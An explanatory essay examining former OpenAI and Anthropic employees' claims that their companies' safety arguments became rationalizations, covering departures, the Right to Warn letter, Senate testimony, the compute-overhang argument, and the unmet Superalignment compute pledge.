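# Former AI employees on how safety arguments became rationalizations

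## Who left, what they said, and the question it raises

Since 2024, employees have steadily left OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general AI models) and said publicly that safety was losing out to speed, money or rivalry. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and have acknowledged that it could be very dangerous.

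Beyond complaining of neglect, some former employees say the companies' safety arguments had turned into rationalizations, or reasons given for choices someone had already made on other grounds. This is much harder to check than, for example, how many safety researchers a company employs, because it is a claim about why people believed or said what they did.

### A nonprofit with a safety mission

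OpenAI is at the centre of most of these accounts, partly because of how it began. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Human-level AI might do enormous good, or enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly. The founders therefore thought the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, which a company with shareholders can't easily promise to do.

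In a private email to Musk in May 2015, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that there was almost definitely no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November, according to correspondence that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The May email shows that the argument for racing is older than OpenAI's investors, which counts against the view that the company made it up later to please them. But Altman was about to start an AI lab when he wrote it, so he may have had his own interest in the argument.

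In the 2018 charter that set out its mission, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also made an unusual pledge to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI attracted people who already worried about AI. Twelve former employees later told a federal court that executives had repeatedly stressed the importance of the nonprofit's control, and that this structure had helped with recruitment (The Star, *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, 2025). Jan Leike, who worked on controlling AI smarter than people, wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do that research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance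 researcher, joined in 2022 hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*).

OpenAI has since changed some of the wording. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit. Desmarais (2026) found in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project, although in them OpenAI does foresee working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

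### The reasons staff heard

Why would people build a technology they think might be catastrophic? The companies answer with safety rationales, which are arguments that building or releasing powerful AI, or opposing a rule, makes the world safer. Staff heard three main ones.

One safety argument is that careful people should be at the front, because someone will build AGI anyway and, in the words of OpenAI's charter, "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Another is that gradual release lets society adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and institutions time to understand them and to regulate while the stakes are still low. A third is that a leading company can shape the rules. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the plan as of 2022 was to evaluate the long-term risks, get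 voluntary commitments about what to do when AI crossed dangerous thresholds, and use the results as a template for law.

The argument for having careful people at the front is, if anything, stronger at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies, described it in a resignation thread reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). According to Coxon, colleagues at Anthropic believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves despite the risk.

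These are serious arguments, and many thoughtful people accept them. They are also very convenient, because each supports something an ambitious technology company would want to do even without a safety mission: build the best model, release it, and have a say when governments write the rules. That doesn't make them wrong, but outsiders can learn very little from a company's enthusiasm for them.

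The rationales came with conditions that outsiders can check, since a company that means a condition should act differently when it is met. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI committed to changing its plans for continuous release significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and favoured independent audits before new releases. It also wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models.

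### Timeline

- November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid", and takes him back five days later under pressure from employees and investors, as Fortune (2025) recounted.
- April 2024: Kokotajlo quits OpenAI and refuses to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticize the company.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign, and OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team they led, which it had set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people.
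- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, ask for protection for staff who raise concerns about risk. Their letter is Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- August 2024: OpenAI writes against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders write to the bill's sponsor to dispute the company's reasons.
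- October 2024: Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, leaves.
- January 2025: Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly explains his departure.
- April 2025: Twelve former employees ask to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI within days of each other, two of the departures in Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).
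- March 2026: Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigns over the company's Pentagon contract, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies sign an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
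- October 2026: David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, explains in *The Atlantic* why he quit.

The length of this list is some evidence in itself, but the counts mix different kinds of departures. The Decoder's seven departures include two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks. Sutskever, the most senior person to leave, wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Kokotajlo's estimate is more informative. He told Goldman that of about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 were left by August 2024. He didn't think the people who left had coordinated. He saw them as "individually giving up", though he said he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

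Attention is an even worse guide to credibility. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's very similar one in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since the public had already turned against data centers by September 2026, and warns that Coxon's reach doesn't make his claim more credible than earlier ones. The fact that people still working at Anthropic backed parts of what Coxon wrote matters more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, agreed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His comments support Coxon's view of the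 danger but don't settle whether the company's stated reasons for carrying on are its real ones.

### Four ways to give the same reason

Take a father who tells his family that the big SUV is the safest car for the children.

Maybe he compared the crash tests before he had a favourite, took the bad results as seriously as the good ones, and decided the SUV was better. His wife read the same tests just as fairly and prefers the estate car. This is sincere disagreement, where people read the evidence even-handedly and reach different views of the best strategy.

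Or maybe he already wanted the SUV after seeing it in the showroom. He does read the tests, but he stops when he finds one he likes and looks for flaws in the ones he doesn't. He sincerely believes the reasons he gives, but this is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

Or he knows the SUV did badly, and calls it the safest because his wife won't argue with the children's safety. This is bad faith, which means giving a reason one knows to be false or does not hold.

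Rationalizing means giving a reason for a choice that was made on other grounds, whether or not the speaker believes the reason. The father who fell for the car and the father who lied about it are both rationalizing, because both chose the car for its looks and turned to the crash tests afterwards, but only the one who lied is dishonest. This is why "their safety arguments are rationalizations" is a weaker accusation than "they are lying", although people often hear the two as the same.

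The SUV might also really be the safest car in every version of the story. So checking whether a safety rationale is sound can't establish whether it drove the decision or whether anyone was fooling themselves. A chief executive, a safety researcher and a lobbyist at the same company can also all give the same rationale, one from conviction, one from wishful thinking and one because it persuades people.

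### What the accounts allege

Most of the people in the timeline accuse their former employers of something narrower than rationalization. Robinson objects to OpenAI's heavy reliance on iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in steps and fixing the problems that use reveals. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He could hold this view and still accept that OpenAI sincerely believes in the policy. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Brundage's statement that no frontier company, including his own employer, is ready for AGI, quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, is a judgment about how hard the problem is. Even Coxon, despite the alarm in his thread,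 did not call the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure it operates under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

| Allegation | Who makes it | The charge in brief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promises | Twelve former OpenAI employees | OpenAI abandoned the nonprofit mission that drew them | Goldman |
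| Broken promises (predicted) | Zoë Hitzig | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to override its own rules | Tech Brew |
| Dishonesty | Todor Markov, one of the twelve | Altman misled employees | The Decoder |
| Dishonesty | Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders | OpenAI's complaints about SB 1047 "do not seem in good faith" | Goldman |
| Beliefs bent by incentives | Daniel Kokotajlo | Companies conclude what their incentives favour | Goldman |
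| Beliefs bent by incentives | Jacob Coxon | Excessive fear of rivals can help justify pushing ahead | Axios |
| Careless culture | Jan Leike | Safety came second to products | Fortune |
| Careless culture | David Robinson | OpenAI sprints between launches without enough care | The Express Tribune |
| Different estimate of risk | Miles Brundage | No frontier company is ready for AGI | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
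| Different estimate of risk | Steven Adler | The race to AGI is a very risky gamble | Fortune |

Some cases don't fit these categories. Kalinowski made a different argument, objecting to what customers might do with the technology. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Sharma wrote of how hard it is to let values govern actions but did not specify why he was leaving, so placing him in any row would be a guess. The board's complaint about Altman's candor belongs with dishonesty, but it came from directors rather than staff. According to The Decoder, a law firm that investigated after his return judged the dismissal unjustified.

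When Hilton and colleagues wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", they were describing what companies will do. Hitzig's worry about advertising is also about conduct. An executive can give in to such an incentive while seeing the facts clearly. Rationalization, as in the example of the father in the showroom, requires the incentive to change what people believe, and of the people in the table, only Kokotajlo and Coxon allege that.

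Kokotajlo makes two charges that are in tension. He says OpenAI's leaders talked themselves into believing that winning the race was good for humanity, which would mean they were sincere when they said so, but he also says their complaints about SB 1047 were in bad faith. The charges can both be true if they concern different subjects or different parts of the company, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Coxon is more tentative, telling Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China.

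## The view that incentives shaped what people at the companies believed

Kokotajlo made the charge most plainly in August 2024, when he told Goldman it was no surprise that AI companies decide it would be "good for humanity for them to win the race to AGI", because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Staff at OpenAI could argue about strategy honestly while their pay, their friends and their employer's plans all nudged them toward that conclusion.

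### How the belief would spread

Kokotajlo gave Goldman the pieces of a mechanism rather than a worked-out theory, but the pieces fit together well.

Few employees work out for themselves whether their company should be racing to build AGI. Most learn from colleagues which views are considered reasonable and which eccentric, and Kokotajlo said that what most people at a company think strongly influences this. An engineer who hears every day that careful people must build AGI first will soon assume it is true, and will ask for evidence only from people who doubt it.

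Incentives also influence what most employees believe, and money is the most obvious one. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that when the board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Their equity stood to be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI became more commercial. It would be unfair to conclude that they backed him for the money, since many may simply have thought the board had behaved badly. But nearly everyone with a view on how fast OpenAI should move also held equity whose value depended on its pace.

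Next, the doubters leave. Kokotajlo said in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that he "gradually lost hope" that OpenAI would become a company able to handle AGI responsibly. He thought it was massively underinvesting in the technical work of controlling AGI. Departures like his shift the balance of opinion inside a company without changing anyone's mind. If 30 of 100 employees think racing is a mistake and 20 of those 30 resign, the doubters' share falls from 30% to 12.5%, and new hires encounter much less disagreement.

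Finally, other departments gain a say over what researchers publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish work about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to release. This also affects debate inside the company, because publishing lets a minority get support from independent researchers. A researcher who expects trouble over a paper may well pick another subject, which leaves less evidence for the next doubter. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said companies also have an incentive to patch signs of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) without telling anyone.

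OpenAI responded to Goldman's article by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. The article also gives some evidence that the doubters didn't always lose. Some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and OpenAI had just given a board seat to Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security.

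What Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about disagreements inside the companies supports his view. He said most staff don't think alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is very difficult. They expect to solve problems as they arise, so they see no need to slow down. A smaller but significant group, he said, thinks alignment is hard and unsolved, but also wants to win the race so that their company has a lead it can use for safety work when things get intense.

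People who disagree about how hard alignment is, perhaps the most important technical question in their field, agree that their employer should race. That should make them a bit nervous. If they would race whether alignment is easy or hard, it's difficult to see what anyone could discover about alignment that would make them stop.

Kokotajlo's theory predicts near-universal support for racing among AI company employees, but hiring alone would also produce it. Most people who think the race is a terrible idea never apply, so support would be nearly universal even if every employee reasoned impeccably and the job changed no one's views. People without OpenAI equity can also be relaxed about AGI. Goldman notes that Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford, was among the prominent researchers who thought the safety community's fears were overhyped.

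To tell the two explanations apart, one would want to track whether people's views changed after they joined, and whether the views of those with more to gain changed more. In his interviews, Kokotajlo describes the general pattern but doesn't identify a colleague who changed in this way.

He is also more cautious about the industry's leaders than his best-known line suggests. When Douthat (2025) asked about their psychology in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Kokotajlo said it was hard to tell what they really thought, because nobody should take their words at face value. He was confident only that they had discussed the dangers, including loss of control and an AI-backed dictatorship, for years. By his account, then, they knew about the dangers, but it is unclear whether their reasons for carrying on were sound or just convenient.

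### The open letter and the Senate testimony

Kokotajlo had already helped to organize *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2024 letter. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

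The letter claims that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can't fix the problem. The signatories probably had OpenAI in mind. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that OpenAI capped shareholders' returns so that it would not be tempted to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI was also governed by a nonprofit that could override commercial interests. It therefore agreed with its critics that ordinary incentives were dangerous for a company building AGI, and could hardly call the worry cynical. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's unusual structure had dealt with those incentives.

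The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish critics through their vested financial benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
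- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These measures address who hears bad news and would not require a company to slow down. That focus makes sense if the worry is that people inside can't judge their own work fairly. Dissenters who can speak safely have less reason to quit, and a communications department has less control over a concern once a regulator has heard it.

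OpenAI gave the press a statement about its record and the value of debate, and later gave Goldman much the same one. According to Platformer, it also created an anonymous hotline for staff and, after Vox reported on its agreements, said it was removing some of their more onerous language. That change partly met the first request, but the second was for an independent channel, which a company hotline is not.

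Platformer was sympathetic to the signatories but thought their charges lacked substance. In the accompanying *New York Times* article, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories could fairly reply that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more, and that this was the point of the letter, but readers can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen.

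William Saunders, another signatory, gave a more concrete account when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, after three years on OpenAI's technical staff. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He also described long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4, even though OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously.

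Fortune (2024) also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI gave staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

Saunders blamed the situation more than the people. He told the senators that the incentives to put speed first "apply to the entire industry", so he wanted a law requiring outside tests before and after release. He had lost faith that companies would make responsible decisions about AGI on their own.

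All of this evidence is about what OpenAI did. Its managers could have allowed bad security because they had persuaded themselves that theft was unlikely, or because they knew the risk and accepted it. Kokotajlo's remarks to 80,000 Hours favour the second explanation, which may involve recklessness but not self-deception. He said that AI companies could do much more to stop Chinese spies by keeping research teams apart and strictly limiting access to their models, but that they had "explicitly decided" that this would put them behind their rivals.

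### People describing their own reasoning

Kokotajlo and Saunders were mostly making claims about other people's minds, which even a close colleague has to guess at. People describing their own reasoning have an advantage, but motivated reasoning is strongest in people who don't notice it, so those most affected may never report it.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. The companies make a similar argument when they say that someone will build AGI anyway. Hinton called his own version an excuse, though it could still be true. He was also looking back on his career with some regret, so we know that he comforted himself with this thought afterwards, but not whether it had guided him at the time.

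Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, was less specific but described the present. He wrote in his resignation letter, published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, that he had seen how hard it is to live by one's values, both "within myself" and in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this to mean that commercial growth had pulled Anthropic away from its founding principles. That may be true, but Sharma doesn't say so in the letter. He never mentions money, says society as a whole has the same failing, and thanks his colleagues for their willingness to "stand for what is good". He had described his concerns in more detail in internal documents, which he says confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing.

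Sharma's letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic felt strong pressure. It's weaker evidence that the pressure changed what he or anyone else believed, because people can give in to pressure without changing their beliefs.

Hitzig's essay for *The New York Times*, reprinted by DT Next, comes a little closer to describing what people at the company believed. She had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced models, and hoped to get ahead of the problems they would cause. By February 2026 she thought the company had "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". Motivated reasoning often looks like this from outside, because people stop looking for evidence once they find some they like.

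OpenAI had promised that advertisements in ChatGPT would carry clear labels, sit below the answers and not influence them. Hitzig expected the first ones to comply, but her main argument was that later ones might not, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". As a precedent, she cited Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually abandoned those commitments under pressure from its advertising model.

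She thought the slide might already have begun at OpenAI. Its principles forbid it to increase engagement solely to earn more from advertising, but reports suggested it was already tuning its models for daily active users. Because the rule includes the word "solely", anyone at OpenAI who wants a more engaging chatbot can sincerely find another reason for it, such as helpfulness, and believe they are keeping the promise without ever deciding to break it.

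Hitzig did not object to advertising itself, since AI is expensive and someone has to pay for it. She suggested charging business customers more to subsidize free users, giving an independent board binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or placing users' data in a trust or cooperative. These remedies are sensible if she is right about the cause, because they would change what the company gains from bending a rule without requiring better people to run it.

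The clearest support for any part of Kokotajlo's mechanism comes from OpenAI's economists. Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality work. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes WIRED's report that his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about research showing that AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

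Cunningham worked on a different team and subject from Kokotajlo and left more than a year later, but he described much the same pressure on publication. The evidence is limited because WIRED's sources were anonymous and Cunningham declined to comment. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. OpenAI also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

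Cunningham noticed the pressure and quit, so it doesn't seem to have changed his beliefs. If the account is right, the people at risk are colleagues who stay and get used to the pressure, and outside readers who see the encouraging papers and never learn that there might have been less encouraging ones.

### The compute overhang

The best test of the incentive view would be a safety argument that at first supported a company's plans but later did not. Critics think they have found one in the argument about a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make AI progress very sudden.

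Altman argued in February 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would probably make takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes this passage, from the original text of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. OpenAI considered a slower takeoff easier to make safe because people would have more time to find problems and adapt.

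According to this argument, it's safer to reach AGI while advanced chips are still scarce, because they get cheaper and more plentiful every year. Suppose the first AGI needs a million chips. If developers build it when the world has only slightly more than a million, they have to wait for factories to make more before they can train a much bigger system or run many more copies. If they first build it ten years later, when the world has 50 million chips, they could scale up fifty times almost at once.

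The argument is clever, and some people with no stake in OpenAI find it plausible. It is also extremely convenient for a company that wants to build AGI quickly, because it implies that speed is the cautious option. But it clearly holds only if the company isn't also trying to make chips plentiful.

In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to do that. He was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's chip-making capacity. One person familiar with the plans said the project might need as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the value of all the chips sold in 2023.

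Lovely pointed out the contradiction almost immediately. He didn't believe Altman would raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Cheaper computing power would speed up AI without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of it. Vox later reported that the fundraising had also alarmed safety-minded employees at OpenAI, in a passage that Tsai (2024) reproduces in *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI*. The passage also mentions Altman's approaches to autocratic governments, so chips may not have been their only worry.

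There are several innocent explanations, and they differ a lot in quality.

One argument is that the new chips would never sit idle. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and still called compute "a product constraint". eWeek's *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble* reports Altman saying that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer for lack of capacity. If customers use every chip as soon as it arrives, no unused stock builds up. But a company can move chips from answering customers' questions to training or running a new system. Takeoff depends on how much computing power developers could redirect after a breakthrough, and a busy data center adds almost as much to that as an idle one.

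A better explanation is that AGI might need more chips than the world had. Astral Codex Ten estimated at the time that each generation of GPT cost about 30 times as much as the one before, which would put GPT-6 at $75 billion and GPT-7 at $2 trillion. On those numbers, continuing would cost roughly trillions of dollars, and a developer who uses every available chip at each step never builds up much of an overhang. But the factories would keep running after the first AGI is finished. The faster they make chips, the faster its successors can grow, and Altman's 2023 argument relied on limited chip production to slow that growth.

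He may also have cared more about widely shared access to AGI, which the 2023 post called for. A chip shortage makes access expensive, and a reasonable person could accept a somewhat faster takeoff so that more people could use the technology.

Altman may instead have changed his mind, or never held the view very firmly. The post attributed the preference for short timelines and slow takeoff to "many of us" rather than to OpenAI as a whole. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be great to hear that from him.

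The case is suggestive because Altman used the overhang argument to support moving fast in the company's most important public statement on AGI, but then tried to expand the chip supply even though the argument counted against it. An argument that really guides someone's decisions should sometimes lead them to give up something they want. Altman had also made the case for getting to AGI before Google in his 2015 email to Musk, nearly eight years before that statement, so the overhang was at most another reason for a conclusion he already liked.

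Still, people can reasonably keep a conclusion after losing one reason for it if they have others. Critics also picked this case because it looks bad, and it concerns only one man. Altman's behavior fits motivated reasoning better than it fits a careful strategist acting on the overhang argument, but it fits equally well with him never having believed that argument. Private notes showing whether he thought about overhangs while planning the chip project would be much better evidence than his two public positions.

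### Conclusions the incentives did not favour

Some senior people at AI companies have reached inconvenient conclusions, which few would do if incentives determined what they believed. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). At least 1,100 employees signed July's open letter on pacing AI development, and many of them presumably own equity too.

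Kokotajlo could reasonably answer that he was describing a pressure that some people resist. A more suspicious defender of his view might add that a slowdown for everyone hurts the leading companies much less than slowing down alone, and could even protect their lead. OpenAI was not slowing its own research that summer. In a blog post published alongside Pachocki's, the company said that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-August, The Next Web reports, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human researcher.

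But if incentives explain the convenient beliefs and subtler incentives explain the inconvenient ones, no belief could count against the theory. Kokotajlo's version is worth taking seriously because it can be tested. It implies that people with a lot to gain from racing should find it hard to conclude that the race is going too fast. Pachocki had as much reason as almost anyone at OpenAI to avoid that conclusion, but he published it on the company's blog.

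## The view that leaders knowingly went back on their word

Some insiders make a harsher charge than the one about incentives. They say OpenAI's leaders, especially Altman, told people things they knew were untrue. Supporting this charge requires evidence of what a particular person knew when he spoke.

A broken promise doesn't by itself show that leaders knowingly went back on their word. A father might promise in January to take his children camping in August, then stay home with them instead. Maybe he never meant to go. Maybe work got busy and he talked himself into believing that the children had lost interest. Or maybe the campsite flooded. The children can't tell which it was from the missed trip alone, and asking him at Christmas won't help much, because by then he will have had months to settle on a version of events. A text to his brother in January, admitting that he only promised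 the trip to keep them quiet, would show that he never meant to go.

Memos, messages and diaries from the time count for more than later recollection because their writers didn't know how things would turn out, and most of them weren't preparing for a trial. But a diary by the person who made the promise is much better evidence of what he believed than a memo by his accuser, which mainly shows what the accuser believed.

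### A fifth of the computing power

Critics most often cite a promise from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the July 2023 post that announced the Superalignment team. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to making AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intent. Leike, who was about to lead the team with Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

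Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share in a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike complained about the shortage when he resigned. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

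In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's account of the investigation.

That was probably a breach of what most people thought OpenAI had promised, but less clearly a breach of what it wrote. The company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all it would ever own, and gave itself four years to provide it. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023, it owed 20 by July 2027. Spread evenly, that is 5 a year, or about 4 in the first ten months.

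One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how the promised share of compute would be calculated. The promise could even have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that reading, *The New Yorker*'s figure was consistent with the promise, though it's hard to imagine anyone using that offer to recruit researchers.

In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the commitment and what steps it was taking to do so. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in the summer of 2024 that the company would uphold the promise, and Altman said the same on social media, as NDTV (2024) reported. Kwon's letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than a specific team. It restated the 20% figure but did not say how much had been provided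 so far.

The original post partly supports Kwon, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer. Counting routine safety work on ChatGPT towards the 20% would be a very loose reading of the promise. Kwon's answer also doesn't explain why managers kept turning down requests from the team that OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet".

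Timing is the best clue to whether the pledge was a lie, but Kahn's sources disagree about it. Five said the compute shortage got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. This account fits the possibility that events overtook the plan or, less kindly, that the team lost its budget because its leader lost a power struggle. One source disputed this and said the problems had been there from the start. That could mean nobody had ever set the compute aside, but it could also mean the company announced a big round number before working out how to deliver it, which would be careless but not quite lying.

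The leaders may also have changed their minds. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman set out an approach that, in Kahn's description, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Anyone who came to that view in early 2024 could have moved chips away from Superalignment in good faith. According to Tech Brew, Altman told *The New Yorker* that he isn't on the same wavelength as much of the traditional work on AI safety. He said this in 2026, and the remark doesn't show when he began to feel that way. If he already did in July 2023, he let his company make a very large promise to a kind of research he didn't much believe in.

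A shortage of chips is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute while its supply was growing quickly. By the company's own figures, its capacity grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 level would be about 2% of the 2025 level. Chips may have been desperately short while the team existed, but growth has made the pledge much easier to keep, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to do so. The compute budget from the summer of 2023 would be the most useful document, because it would show whether anyone had planned to deliver.

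### Sutskever's memos and the board

In 2023, before the board fired Altman, Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn questioning in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, shows that he thought the right response was to fire Altman and that he sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

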